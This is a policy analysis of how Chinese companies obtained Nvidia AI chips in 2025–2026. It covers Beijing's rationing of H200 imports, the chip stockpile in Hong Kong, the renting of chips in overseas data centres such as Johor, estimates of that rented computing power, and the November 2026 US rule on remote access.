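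| Case-by-case approval of H200 purchases | 2026 | National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC) | Press reports |

The CAC, China's internet regulator, summoned Nvidia to explain alleged "backdoors" in the H20, hidden features that might let an outsider track a chip or shut it down. The regulator cited Chinese laws on cybersecurity, data security and personal information, according to *Acceleration or Autonomy?*, Wang and Delach's study of the Chinese debate for Georgetown University's Emerging Technology Observatory. Nvidia denied the allegations. The summons did not ban H20 purchases, but Wang and Delach think it did enough damage to keep the chip out of critical infrastructure and military work.

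Regulators then pressured buyers directly. Bloomberg reported in August 2025 that officials had sent companies notices discouraging use of the H20, especially for government work. In some notices, officials asked why the company needed an Nvidia chip when Chinese ones were available. In September the Financial Times reported that the CAC had told ByteDance, Alibaba and others to stop testing the RTX Pro 6000D and cancel their orders. Nvidia had designed this cheaper card to stay below the American memory threshold. It needed no American licence, so only Beijing was blocking it.

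Reuters reported in November 2025 that Beijing had banned foreign AI chips, whoever the supplier was, from new data centres that had received any state money. Projects less than 30% complete had to remove foreign chips or cancel plans to buy them, and regulators would decide on more advanced projects one by one. Under this ban, a private company building with its own money could still buy from Nvidia if it could get the chips into the country.

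Chinese customs officers enforce Beijing's limits at the border. In October 2025 the Financial Times reported that they had tightened checks at major ports, first to enforce the guidance against the H20 and RTX Pro 6000D and later to catch smuggled chips as well. In mid-January 2026, the week the American licensing rule took effect, customs officials told import agents that H200s could not enter the country, according to Reuters. Officials also told technology companies not to buy H200s unless they had to.

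Since then Beijing has moved from refusing the chips to rationing them. Every H200 purchase needs approval from the NDRC, China's economic planning agency, according to Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China, ByteDance and Tencent take deliveries*, which draws on the Financial Times. This gives the agency more control than a published threshold would, because it can favour one company over another and change its policy without repealing a rule. It also makes Chinese policy harder to follow than the American rule, because outsiders have no text to read and can only compare what companies say officials told them with how many chips arrive.

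### The Chinese debate over the H200

Officials have said little publicly about why they restrict purchases, so the best evidence is commentary in state newspapers and other outlets close to policymakers. Wang and Delach surveyed this commentary to see how Chinese writers responded to Trump's approval of H200 sales. Their survey shows which arguments Chinese authorities were willing to see in print, but not how much each one influenced officials' decisions.

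Supporters of imports point first to China's shortage of computing power. Chinese companies already use AI in shopping, logistics, finance and manufacturing, and supporters argue that these companies have plenty of ideas and engineers. With too few good chips, companies take longer to train each model and cannot offer the finished product as widely.

In July 2025 People's Daily, the Communist Party's newspaper, published an interview acknowledging that the Nvidia chip then available to China could not meet the needs of training trillion-parameter models. Wang and Delach identify this chip as the H200, but it must have been the H20 at that date. Securities Times, a state-run financial newspaper, reported that the H100 and H200 were still better suited to heavy training work.

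The most common objection is that Washington could cut off supply again. In April 2025 it stopped H20 sales without warning, leaving Chinese companies with systems built around a chip they could no longer buy. The official newspaper Economic Daily argued in December 2025 that temporarily loosening the restrictions could not repair trust, because buyers would still have to plan for the next interruption. A month later, Foreign Ministry spokesperson Mao Ning again called American chip restrictions coercion.

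Software also makes customers dependent on Nvidia. Engineers program Nvidia chips with CUDA, Nvidia's own set of tools, and must adapt their code to run it on CANN, Huawei's equivalent. Switching gets harder as they build more on CUDA. The July 2025 People's Daily interview included a warning that Nvidia uses CUDA to lock customers in, and a call for China to build its own developer tools.

Jensen Huang and David Sacks, a former adviser to Trump on AI, supported the sales, saying that selling China older chips would earn money and keep Chinese companies dependent on American software. Chinese commentators noticed this and presented the H200 as a way for Washington to profit from old technology while restoring China's dependence on it. Because American supporters had described these effects as benefits, the Chinese worry is hard to dismiss as mere protectionism.

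Protecting Chinese chipmakers is still one argument against buying Nvidia chips. Companies such as Huawei need large customers for revenue and to learn what goes wrong when thousands of their chips run together. An H200 in a Chinese data centre may displace an Ascend that Huawei could have learned from. Economic Daily wrote that Chinese AI chips were becoming more than an emergency substitute and had already reached official procurement lists. Beijing is also supporting its chip industry with subsidies of as much as $70 billion, according to Wang and Delach. Whether restricting imports helps Chinese chipmakers more than it hurts Chinese AI developers is a separate question.

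Security concerns seem to matter less to the overall policy than the other objections. In an August 2025 commentary, People's Daily asked how China could trust Nvidia without convincing proof that its chips were safe. Such doubts are a good reason to keep the chips out of government systems, but they do not easily explain why Beijing limits purchases by private companies while letting those companies train their most valuable models on some H200s.

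Both sides accept that Nvidia's chips are better for training and that China should eventually make its own. They disagree about how long Chinese companies can wait and how far they can rely on Washington in the meantime. Buying Nvidia's chips makes most sense if Chinese chips will take many years to catch up and American policy stays stable.

### Rationing in 2026

Beijing's decisions since January have fallen between the two positions. Soon after customs officials turned the H200 away, the government authorised Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance to buy 400,000 of the chips, according to Wang and Delach. The companies did not place orders at first, partly because the approvals came with restrictive terms. Officials were also considering requiring companies to buy a quota of Chinese chips with every H200 order.

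The United States caused some of the delay that followed. In early February the State Department was pressing for tighter conditions and a national security review before customers could receive their licences. By May, BIS had cleared about ten Chinese companies but no chips had arrived, so American licensing could no longer explain the whole delay.

In July, Beijing began to let some chips in. The Information reported that officials had told Alibaba, ByteDance and the AI developer DeepSeek that they could buy limited numbers of H200s for training. Total approvals might come to fewer than 200,000, half the January figure. Each company had to explain why a Chinese chip would not meet its needs, a requirement Feng (2026) also noted in *Game-changer?*. Analysts told Feng that the policy was a compromise to "temporarily ease the frontier training bottleneck" while Chinese chipmakers improved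 their products. Shi Shenchang, a Shanghai export-controls lawyer, similarly said that Chinese chips were unlikely to fill the gap in the near term.

Officials wanted companies to use Chinese processors for inference where they could. Replacing an H200 with Huawei's Ascend 950DT reduces performance much less in the decode stage of inference than in training, because the H200 does about twice as much arithmetic but has only 20% more memory bandwidth. The policy also gives Chinese chipmakers the larger and steadier source of demand, since inference continues for as long as people use a model.

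The first sizeable deliveries followed within weeks. Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia H200 Chips Reach China in Small Shipments* (2026), citing the Financial Times, reported that ByteDance and Tencent had each received about 10,000 H200s by 18 August and that a few other companies expected similar shipments. For training, one H200 is worth two of Huawei's newest chip, the 950DT, so each delivery was equivalent to about 20,000 950DTs. The 10,000 H200s make a useful cluster, but they are only a tenth of the 100,000 chips that the United States would allow each company to buy.

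### Chips that must stay in Hong Kong

Beijing wanted each company to keep most of its remaining 90,000 chips outside mainland China. Regulators told the companies they could send the chips to Hong Kong, which is part of China but has its own customs system. According to the Financial Times, the aim was to support Chinese chipmakers. Beijing probably reasoned that companies unable to install H200s in their mainland data centres would have to fill them with Chinese chips.

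In principle a company could still use its H200s in Hong Kong. An engineer in Shenzhen can send a training job to a data centre there and download the finished model. American export rules treat Hong Kong as part of China, so the exporter needs the same kind of licence for either destination. Chips that a Chinese company owned and ran in Hong Kong would therefore count as licensed imports in the domestic-share calculation, and only those it rented abroad would count as remote access.

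The practical obstacle is electricity. Hong Kong cannot power the chips that Beijing wants to send there, Tom's Hardware reported in August. The scale of the problem follows from the hardware. A standard server with eight H200s draws up to 10.2 kilowatts, or almost 1.3 kilowatts per chip:

- one company's 90,000 chips: 11,250 servers × 10.2 kilowatts ≈ 115 megawatts
- 600,000 chips: 75,000 servers × 10.2 kilowatts ≈ 765 megawatts

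These figures leave out cooling. The larger figure is about three-quarters of the output of a big nuclear reactor, and Hong Kong would need to supply it continuously to a few buildings. Building the data centres and grid connections would take years, by which time the H200 would be even further behind Nvidia's newest chips. The offer of Hong Kong is therefore worth much less to buyers than one would expect from the number of chips.

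About 600,000 H200s were in storage in Hong Kong, according to two people familiar with the matter cited in AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026), a Reuters report of 6 November. Beijing had not approved large-scale imports into the mainland. The stockpile adds nothing to China's computing power until someone installs the chips or Beijing lets them across the border.

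Mainland prices suggest that buyers would buy many more chips if they could. By the end of October, sellers were asking more than 6 million yuan (about $890,000) for a server with eight H200s, roughly three times the price a year earlier. Chinese buyers were reportedly paying Nvidia $27,000 per chip in early 2026, or $216,000 for eight. The server's other parts are expensive too, but they are unlikely to explain a fourfold difference.

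### How many H200s have arrived

Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, gave the first official assessment of deliveries when he testified to the House Foreign Affairs Committee on 14 July 2026. He said there had been "minimal exports of any H200s to China so far", according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026). Quaggin (2026), in *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals*, reports that he also called the quantity "trivial" and included Hong Kong as well as the mainland. Kessler had a reason to play the number down because he was defending the policy before critical lawmakers. But his account fits the other evidence, since no deliveries had taken place in May and the first reports of 10,000-chip shipments came a month after the hearing.

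By November, several large Chinese internet companies had received about 10,000 chips each, according to one of Reuters' sources. Grunewald (2026) estimated in *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?* on 11 November that about 40,000 H200s had entered the mainland since December 2025. That total would match deliveries to four companies but would be too low if "several" meant six or seven.

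Nvidia's accounts provide a separate check. In late August, when the first H200s had already gone to China, the company still forecast no revenue from data-centre chips there, as Stan (2026), in *Nvidia ships first H200 chips to China, but expects no data-centre revenue*, reported. Its official outlook for the quarter, published by NVIDIA, put total revenue at about $108 billion with no data-centre computing sales to China. In the event it sold $2.4 billion worth of licensed Hopper products to China in the three months to 25 October, as AsiaOne reported from the November earnings call. At $27,000 each, that would be:

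$2.4 billion ÷ $27,000 ≈ 89,000 chips

This is more than twice Grunewald's estimate, which he published six days before Nvidia disclosed the revenue. Both figures could be right. Nvidia did not separate mainland sales from Hong Kong sales, so about half the chips may have stayed in Hong Kong. The average price may also have risen since early 2026, and at $60,000 a chip the same revenue would mean only 40,000 chips. Some of the revenue may have come from complete server boards or from H20s, which also belong to the Hopper family. The $2.4 billion makes a mainland total far above 90,000 unlikely, but it cannot confirm Grunewald's estimate of 40,000.

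The revenue also suggests that Nvidia still owned most of the chips stockpiled in Hong Kong. At $27,000 each, 600,000 H200s would be worth $16.2 billion, nearly seven times what Nvidia sold to China that quarter. In August, Nvidia was reportedly holding about 500,000 H200s that it had built largely for Chinese customers, which is consistent with this conclusion.

The 600,000 figure warrants some caution, however. Kessler had counted very few exports even to Hong Kong by mid-July, so almost all the chips would have had to arrive in under four months. They should also have passed through the United States for testing, incurring the 25% tariff. At $6,750 a chip, the tariff would have come to about $4 billion, a large sum for Nvidia to spend on goods it had not sold.

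| Stage | Number of chips | Period or date |
|---|---|---|
| Companies asked BIS to approve | 3.4 million | December 2025 to May 2026 |
| BIS approved | 879,868 | December 2025 to May 2026 |
| Beijing reportedly authorised | 400,000 | January 2026 |
| Beijing reportedly expected to approve | Fewer than 200,000 | July 2026 |
| In storage in Hong Kong | About 600,000 | Early November 2026 |
| Nvidia sold, at $27,000 each | About 89,000 | Quarter to 25 October 2026 |
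| Reached the mainland | About 40,000 | By 11 November 2026 |

Chip approvals are easy to confuse with deliveries. When the House committee published its licensing records, former US official Chris McGuire said that more than 30% of the AI chips "sent to China" had gone to companies on the Pentagon's list, according to AsiaOne's *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China* (2026). That share is correct for the chips that BIS approved, but BIS approved about 22 times as many chips as were in the mainland, and the records do not show how the chips that arrived were divided among buyers.

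Small quantities of chips have also entered the mainland through intermediaries and indirect routes, according to three of Reuters' sources. Bringing chips in from Hong Kong this way may break Beijing's import rules without breaking American ones. Under American rules, a chip counts as an unlicensed import if it goes to a buyer or location other than those named in its export licence. None of the sources gave a number, and Grunewald's figure of 40,000 covers only H200s that entered after Washington allowed the sales, not the much larger trade in smuggled Nvidia chips.

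### Changes since September

According to reports from the autumn, Beijing was still withholding approval for H200 imports in volume as of 6 November, though more chips reached the large internet companies and Nvidia earned revenue that it had not forecast. On 17 November Nvidia announced that it had stopped shipping, adding its own decision to the obstacles posed by the two governments. Nvidia has not given a specific reason for the halt, but its new chair, Harvey Jones, spoke of "national security dynamics" that were changing its market, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026).

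If Nvidia still owns most of the chips in Hong Kong, the halt probably keeps them there even if Beijing relaxes its limits. The halt also strengthens the Chinese argument against relying on imports, because companies that spent months getting permission from two governments lost their supplier about three months after the first sizeable deliveries. This time, though, Beijing had done much to keep the quantities small.

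Chinese buyers have also turned to a weaker product. In October Reuters reported that ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had ordered more than 3 million of Nvidia's RTX Pro 5500 graphics cards, which comply with American export rules. Their combined list price was above $35 billion, or roughly $11,700 a card. That is almost 15 times Nvidia's licensed Hopper sales to China in the quarter to October. If the cards arrive, they could matter far more to China's supply of computing power than the H200 has. But the orders may not be filled. The CAC told companies to cancel their purchases of the RTX Pro 6000D, which was also a weaker card designed to satisfy American rules.

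## How Chinese companies rent Nvidia chips outside China

A Chinese company can use Nvidia chips without importing them by renting them from a cloud company in another country. It sends its data and code there over the network and downloads the finished model. Until 19 November 2026, this generally needed no American licence, even for Nvidia's Blackwell generation (the B200 and B300), which the United States has never approved for sale to China. Beijing's import limits did not apply either, because nothing passed through Chinese customs.

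Renting has supplied much more computing power than licensed H200 imports. In April 2026 ChinaTalk estimated that Chinese companies could use computing power abroad equal to about 1.03 million H100s, roughly 25 times that of the 40,000 H200s that had reached the mainland by November. The estimate is rough because the cloud companies do not disclose how much they rent to Chinese customers.

### ByteDance and Oracle in Johor

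A cluster in Johor, the Malaysian state next to Singapore, adds more uncertainty to ChinaTalk's estimate than any other cluster. ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, rents chips there from the American cloud company Oracle. The contract is not public, but the companies' other known dealings suggest how they divide the work.

A landlord provides the building, electricity and cooling. In Johor the landlord is probably DayOne, a Singapore data-centre company whose largest customer is ByteDance. Bloomberg's *Oracle Said to Advance Indonesia Cloud Services Plan* (2025) reports that Oracle, already a partner of the company, had agreed to lease DayOne's buildings on the Indonesian island of Batam. Oracle was to be the only tenant there, on land that could support at least 120 megawatts.

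The cloud company buys and owns the Nvidia servers and installs them in halls it leases. Oracle announced a $6.5 billion plan for Malaysian data centres that would give customers access to Nvidia chips, as Evertiq reported in *Oracle to invest $6.5 billion in cloud services centre in Malaysia*. ByteDance then signs a rental contract with Oracle. Chinese customers have reserved much of Southeast Asia's capacity for five to seven years at a time, according to Noah Tan's *The Geopolitical Debates Over Controlling Cloud Compute* (Carnegie Endowment, 2026).

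ByteDance's engineers can do their part of the work from China. They copy the training text and their software to the cluster, start the job and watch its progress over the network. The files are large but manageable. Suppose the training text is 30 trillion tokens at about four bytes each, the finished model has a trillion parameters at one byte each, and the company has a line that carries 10 gigabits per second:

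- sending the text: 120 terabytes, about 27 hours
- downloading the model: 1 terabyte, about 13 minutes

Once the company has the model's weights, it can run them on any suitable chips, including Chinese ones. It needs the rented cluster again only to train further or to serve users from abroad.

DayOne's Nusajaya campus shows how large these sites have become. Epoch AI's *DayOne Nusajaya* (2026) traces its growth:

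| Date | Buildings in operation | Power for computing equipment | Computing power (H100e) |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of 2024 | 2 | 50 megawatts | 34,000 |
| January 2026 | 6 | 240 megawatts | 282,000 |
| October 2026 | 10 | 473 megawatts | 584,000 |

The October figure is about two-thirds of the computing power that Epoch AI expects from all the Ascend chips Huawei makes in 2026. To produce that figure, Epoch AI worked out the power supply from satellite images, cooling equipment and company statements, then estimated how many H100s and B300s it could run. The true figure is lower if DayOne's tenants installed older chips or filled the halls more slowly.

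It is also unclear how much of the campus ByteDance uses. Epoch AI lists the owner of the chips as unknown. According to a summary of a Wall Street Journal investigation by Parekh (2026), in *AI*, ByteDance reportedly accounted for nearly 70% of DayOne's business. If that share held at Nusajaya, ByteDance would have about 409,000 H100e there. Oracle may not own all of those chips, since Epoch AI puts the cost of the campus at $17.9 billion, nearly three times Oracle's announced budget for all of Malaysia.

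### Why renting needed no licence

American controls applied to exporting a chip, so they did not cover ByteDance renting one that Oracle had already installed in Malaysia. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips* explains that in October 2023 BIS introduced a worldwide licence requirement based on where a chip's recipient has its headquarters, which covered Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries. BIS kept this test in January 2026, so ByteDance could not have bought B300s for its own site in Johor, but Oracle could buy them and rent them to ByteDance.

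BIS could restrict such rentals by attaching conditions to export licences for chips going to foreign data centres, but Tan found that it had not historically used this power. It often could not do so for Malaysia, where companies without a Chinese parent could import the chips without a licence. The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 would have required licences worldwide and controlled some models' weights. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, and its replacement took another 18 months.

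It was unclear whether BIS could regulate the rental itself. *US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips* (Stanciuc, 2026) notes that the agency's powers developed around the movement of physical goods. The House of Representatives twice passed a bill that would treat remote access as an export, but the first version stalled in the Senate and the second had not become law when BIS acted. The Commerce Department also drafted a rule to curb chip sales to Malaysia and Thailand, then shelved it.

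Tan points out that allowing rentals earned money for American companies, gave Washington something it could later threaten to cut off, and might let American intelligence agencies see what Chinese developers were doing. The Decoder reported that Nvidia maintained the rules allowed clouds outside China "by design". Critics found it inconsistent to ban the sale of a chip but permit its use.

The legal position before November was open to dispute, however. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) describes its restrictions on data centres with Chinese customers as new, which implies that the earlier rules had left a gap. But it also makes "contestable assertions" about the legality of earlier deployments, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), so some older contracts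 may face a challenge.

### Smaller cloud companies and smaller tenants

The ownership test worked as well for Aolani Cloud, a new company with one main customer, as it did for Oracle, an established company with many. Investors including the Singapore firm K3 Ventures founded Aolani in late 2023, with a holding company in the Cayman Islands. Aolani is a neocloud, a company whose main business is renting out AI chips, and it has leased H100 servers in Malaysia to ByteDance since February 2025, according to The Decoder.

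ByteDance and Aolani then planned a much larger deployment of about 500 Blackwell systems with a total of 36,000 B200s, or roughly 90,000 H100e, according to The Standard's *China's ByteDance gets access to top Nvidia AI chips, WSJ reports*. Aolani would buy the servers from Aivres, which assembles them around Nvidia's chips. The hardware could cost more than $2.5 billion, while Aolani was operating about $100 million worth at the time.

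The Journal's November investigation called ByteDance the anchor customer for the $2.5 billion of hardware, and a company does not usually expand 25-fold without knowing who will pay for it. Aolani says its customers do not own the chips or have any claim on them. That satisfied the ownership test, even though the chips were apparently bought to meet ByteDance's demand.

Nvidia set its own limits, asking cloud partners outside China to keep Chinese customers below a ceiling that has ranged from 30% to 49% and to remove Chinese managers and investors, according to Parekh's summary. A neocloud built around ByteDance would struggle to stay under that ceiling. ByteDance could account for 70% of DayOne's business without DayOne necessarily breaking Nvidia's rule, because DayOne is a landlord and does not rent out the chips itself.

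Tencent similarly agreed in December 2025 to pay a Japanese cloud provider $1.2 billion for access to 15,000 B200s, according to Tan. These chips have the arithmetic power of about 37,500 H100s, nearly four times that of the 10,000 H200s Tencent had received in China by the following August.

In Johor, a firm called Speedmatrix ran Nvidia chips for Alibaba in a data centre belonging to the Malaysian group YTL, according to a New York Times report cited by Tan Ai Leng (2026) in *Malaysia to put data centres on alert over US-blacklisted firms*. When the landlord, operator and user are three different companies, it is harder for outsiders to tell who owns the chips and who uses them.

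Small developers have rented abroad too. INF Tech, a start-up in Shanghai, used about 2,300 Blackwell chips in an Indonesian data centre to train AI for finance and science. Noah Tan considers this enough to adapt a frontier model but orders of magnitude too little to train a new one. That seems too strong for models of the recent past. DeepSeek reported using 2.788 million chip-hours to train its V3 model, on H800s, which have the same arithmetic speed as H100s. If INF Tech's chips were B200s, the calculation would be:

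- 2,300 × 2.5 = 5,750 H100e
- 2,788,000 ÷ 5,750 ≈ 485 hours, or about 20 days

ChinaTalk suspects that DeepSeek understated its total and raises it by half, in which case training would take a month. A cluster this size could still do serious training, though larger models need far more computing and development includes many failed and experimental runs.

| Chinese user | Location | Company supplying or running the chips | Chips | Approximate H100e |
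|---|---|---|---|---|
| ByteDance | Johor, Malaysia | Oracle | Number not public | Unknown |
| ByteDance | Malaysia | Aolani Cloud | 36,000 B200s planned | 90,000 |
| Tencent | Not stated | A Japanese cloud provider | 15,000 B200s | 37,500 |
| INF Tech | Indonesia | Not stated | 2,300 Blackwells | 5,750 |
| Alibaba | Johor, Malaysia | Speedmatrix | Number not public | Unknown |

Chinese companies could also rent inside the United States. ByteDance rented Nvidia chips there from Oracle, and China Telecom made similar moves with other providers, according to reporting by The Information relayed in TweakTown's *Loophole*. The law was even looser there, because selling a chip to a company operating in the United States is not an export, even if the company has a foreign parent. A Chinese group's American subsidiary could therefore in principle buy chips as well as rent them.

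There is much less evidence of Chinese companies using American sites than Southeast Asian ones. Tan thinks they probably avoid American sites because the US government can collect intelligence more easily on its own territory. Another possibility is that they may be using American sites without anyone outside the cloud companies knowing.

### How much computing power Chinese companies rent

ChinaTalk's estimate of 1.03 million H100e is the middle result of a Monte Carlo simulation. The simulation draws a random value from the likely range of each uncertain quantity, adds the values up and repeats this many times. ChinaTalk gives a range of 600,000 to 1.8 million.

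ChinaTalk's estimate relied on inputs of uneven quality. It gave a narrow range for INF Tech, whose chip count was fairly firm, and a wide one for the ByteDance and Oracle cluster. It also used tender documents and press reports to include projects by Tencent and Alibaba and rentals in American, European and other Asian data centres. Finally, it multiplied the total to allow for undiscovered rentals. This adjustment is necessary, but there is no good evidence for how large the multiplier should be.

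King (2026), in *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*, looked for outer limits instead of a central estimate. The upper limit starts with all the major American AI chips and removes those that Chinese customers could not be renting:

- about 20 million H100e: worldwide sales from 2022 to the end of 2025
- about 16 million: without sales to China or to companies that offer no cloud services
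- about 11 million: without the capacity that American frontier developers use
- about 9 million: after a closer look at Nvidia's smaller customers

Nine million H100e is the total available to rent commercially worldwide, so Chinese companies would reach it only if they rented every chip. King's lower limit, 670,000 H100e, is based on reports of actual Chinese rentals, and King thinks the true figure is probably close to it if those reports are accurate.

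Even the lower limit is uncertain. ChinaTalk's range starts below it, at 600,000, and press reports often describe clusters that companies have ordered but not finished. The two estimates also rely on much of the same journalism, so their agreement does little to confirm either. Ordinary cloud customers, in the United States and elsewhere, rent a great many of these chips, which is a stronger reason than that agreement to reject any figure near 9 million.

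Cloud companies hold the records that would show how much Chinese companies rent Nvidia chips outside China. Nvidia's accounts show roughly how many chips it sells, and researchers can work out who bought most of them, but not who uses them on a given day. Epoch AI cannot tell how the biggest cloud companies divide their chips between customers and their own work. ChinaTalk asked the four largest American providers what share of their capacity served Chinese companies, and none would answer. In January 2024, the Biden administration proposed requiring cloud companies to identify their foreign customers, but it never put the requirement into force.

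Small differences in that unknown share change the total considerably. If Chinese companies rented 7% of King's 9 million H100e, they would have about 630,000, and at 20% they would have 1.8 million. Those shares correspond roughly to the two ends of ChinaTalk's range, and the cloud companies publish nothing that would distinguish between them.

ChinaTalk also worked backwards from demand, estimating how much computing power China's AI services and training runs need and allowing for idle chips. It arrived at 2.8 million H100e from all sources. Subtracting the roughly 1.8 million it had counted inside China leaves about 1 million for rentals, but this apparent confirmation depends on the assumption that 20% of all chips are working at any moment. The method cannot narrow the range, because the total falls to 1.9 million at 30%, leaving almost nothing for rentals, and rises to 5.6 million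 at 10%, leaving 3.8 million.

Both estimates date from spring 2026 and may now be too low. Nusajaya alone has added about 300,000 H100e since April, although ChinaTalk and King may already have allowed for some of that growth. A former National Security Council official estimated that Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand were importing some $80 billion of AI chips in 2026, according to Parekh. At about $69,000 per B200, the price of Aolani's planned hardware, $80 billion would buy roughly 2.9 million H100e. Many of those chips serve non-Chinese customers, and trade figures may count some twice as they pass from Singapore to Malaysia. But if a third served Chinese companies, one year of imports would add nearly as much as ChinaTalk's whole estimate.

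### Whether distance prevents training

ChinaTalk qualified its estimate, arguing that latency, the delay in sending data over a network, probably prevents Chinese companies from using these chips for large-scale training. If that were right, rented chips would be useful mainly for inference and smaller jobs, and the 1.03 million H100e figure would greatly overstate their value.

Training depends on the delay between chips inside a cluster, because the chips must keep combining their work. They are metres apart and can exchange results in millionths of a second. The argument confuses this delay with the one between Beijing and Johor, which are about 4,500 kilometres apart. Light in an optical fibre needs at least 45 milliseconds to make that round trip.

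In one common method, several chips share each layer of the model. They combine their results twice per layer as the text passes forward through the model and twice more as corrections pass back. A model with 100 layers needs 400 such exchanges for each batch of text:

- at 10 microseconds each, inside the cluster: 400 × 0.00001 = 0.004 seconds
- at 45 milliseconds each, between Johor and Beijing: 400 × 0.045 = 18 seconds

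Splitting the work this way between Malaysia and China would not work, but a company that rents a cluster in Johor keeps all 400 exchanges there. The link to Beijing carries commands, progress reports and occasional large files, and an engineer would hardly notice a delay of 45 milliseconds. A reader made the same objection in a comment on ChinaTalk's article. Alibaba and ByteDance have reportedly trained their latest models in Southeast Asia, which is hard to reconcile with ChinaTalk's view.

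Latency limits how far a company can combine its clusters. The 1.03 million H100e are spread over many sites in several countries, so a developer cannot easily join them for one very large training run. The size of the largest cluster in one place matters more for such a run than the national total. Distance is a smaller problem for inference, where it adds a short wait before the answer begins. Generating the answer typically takes tens of milliseconds per token, which soon adds up to more than that wait.

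### Data rules, cost and the risk of disconnection

China's limits on sending its users' data abroad are probably a larger obstacle to training on foreign clusters than distance is, as the same reader suggested. Since March 2024, the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) has required a security assessment before a company sends abroad the personal information of more than a million people in a year, or any data that officials class as "important".

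How much this matters depends on the stage of the work. Developers train the first version of a language model mostly on public web pages, books and code, which are easier to send abroad. They often improve it later with records of how people use it, which for a Chinese chatbot include conversations full of personal information. Serving users in China from Johor would also send every new question across the border.

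It therefore makes sense for Chinese companies to do the heavy training abroad and bring the weights home, then use chips in China for later training on Chinese users' data and for serving those users. This also suits Beijing, which wants companies to use Chinese chips for inference. ByteDance can still serve its many foreign users from foreign data centres.

Renting abroad looks cheaper than buying in China. Tencent's Japanese contract works out to $80,000 per B200, or about $32,000 per H100e. In October 2026, the asking price for H200 servers on the mainland was $111,000 per H100e. Huawei's Ascend 950DT cost about $73,000 per H100e, excluding the rest of the server. A rental price also normally covers the building, electricity and maintenance, although Tencent will own none of the hardware when the contract ends. The comparison is rough because the Tencent deal was almost a year older than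 the other prices and its length is unclear.

A tenant that reserves B200s for five to seven years must keep paying for them after Nvidia has released several better generations. It could also lose access much sooner, because the American government can order the cloud company to cut the connection. Whether the tenant would still owe rent depends on contracts that are not public.

Tan warned in May 2026 that Washington could use this threat only once, because cutting Chinese companies off would push them towards Chinese chips. BIS imposed its licence requirement six months later. The host country can add to the uncertainty. By 24 November, Malaysia was preparing an advisory for data-centre operators about companies on American blacklists. On 2 December, Reuters' *Tencent, Alibaba, ByteDance shift Nvidia budgets to domestic chips after US curbs* (2026) reported that the three companies were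 revising their spending plans to favour Chinese suppliers.

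## The November 2026 American rule on remote access

On 19 November 2026 the United States began requiring a licence for advanced chips that serve Chinese companies from data centres abroad. The requirement applies when a data centre gives companies with a Chinese headquarters or parent more than 12 million TPP of computing power, equivalent to about 758 H200s or a little over 200 B300s. Every Chinese rental with a known chip count is far above that. Operators that already had such customers have until 17 February 2027 to get a licence. But by 26 November, some sellers of Nvidia chips were refusing to supply any cloud company with Chinese tenants.

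### From the August review to the rule

The rule was expected. BIS was reviewing remote access by August 2026. That month, Tom's Hardware's *New US export controls reportedly target Chinese access to remote AI servers* described a "cut-down AI diffusion rule" that officials might share with industry as soon as September. Chinese companies reportedly rushed to reserve foreign capacity before the rule arrived, but this probably gained them little because the rule also covers services that were already running.

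Nvidia had said it would not sell to customers that rented more than half their chips to Chinese firms, according to Stan (2026), in *Nvidia sellers reportedly bar neoclouds from renting to Chinese firms*, and some partners reportedly faced ceilings as low as 30%. But under a percentage ceiling, a large cloud company can still rent out many chips. A company with 100,000 H200s could have rented almost 50,000 to Chinese customers under Nvidia's limit, while the American rule allows it 757 before it needs a licence.

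Jensen Huang resigned as Nvidia's chief executive the week before BIS released the rule, according to *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026). The article reports that he resigned after admitting an affair with a former executive of Megaspeed, a Singapore company that American officials suspect of passing Nvidia chips to China. He was back in the job by 4 December, according to SemiAnalysis's *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026).

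BIS released the text on 16 November and put it into force three days later, without asking for public comment first. According to Johnson's *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (2026), BIS cited its powers under the 2018 export control law. Companies can comment until 19 January 2027, and BIS may then revise the rule.

The BIS press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), credited the Treasury Department and the National Security Council with writing the rule. Stan quotes a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations who had "never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS". The White House may not have trusted the agency to write it. The Commerce Department had shelved an earlier draft rule on chip sales to Malaysia and Thailand, and the head of BIS had reportedly pressed staff to approve H200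 exports faster. Shortly before the release, The Information's *Commerce Department Finalizing Long-Awaited AI Remote Access Rule* suggested that the rule could help the department answer its critics.

### A control on chips, not on rental contracts

The rule restricts remote access indirectly, by controlling the supply of chips to data centres, although some news summaries describe it as treating remote access as an export. A company needs a licence to export, re-export or transfer advanced chips if it knows that they will go into a data centre in any foreign country that gives Chinese companies a "significant" amount of computing power. A customer counts as Chinese if it or its ultimate parent has its headquarters in China, so a Singapore subsidiary of ByteDance is included. The same test covers companies from Macau and from some 20 other countries under American arms embargoes.

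Suppose a cloud company orders B300s for a site in Johor and plans to rent them to ByteDance. If the exporter knows of the plan, it needs a licence before it ships the chips. BIS will review the application case by case, which is more lenient than the presumption of denial ByteDance would face if it tried to buy the same chips for its own site in Malaysia.

Now suppose the cloud company buys the chips for an Australian bank, loses the contract and offers the capacity to ByteDance. The chips stay in their racks, but under American export law a change in an item's use or user within a foreign country is a "transfer". The cloud company, or whoever else makes the change, must therefore get the licence. Morrison Foerster points out that this applies even to a company that had no part in the original sale.

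Putting a chip inside a foreign-made server does not avoid the export controls either. Export rules often exempt foreign products that contain only a small share of controlled American parts, but BIS has ruled out that exemption here.

"Knowledge" in American export law includes awareness that something is highly probable, and officials can infer it when a company deliberately avoids finding out. The Bureau of Industry and Security expects exporters, data centres and foreign chip factories to investigate who directly or indirectly owns their customers.

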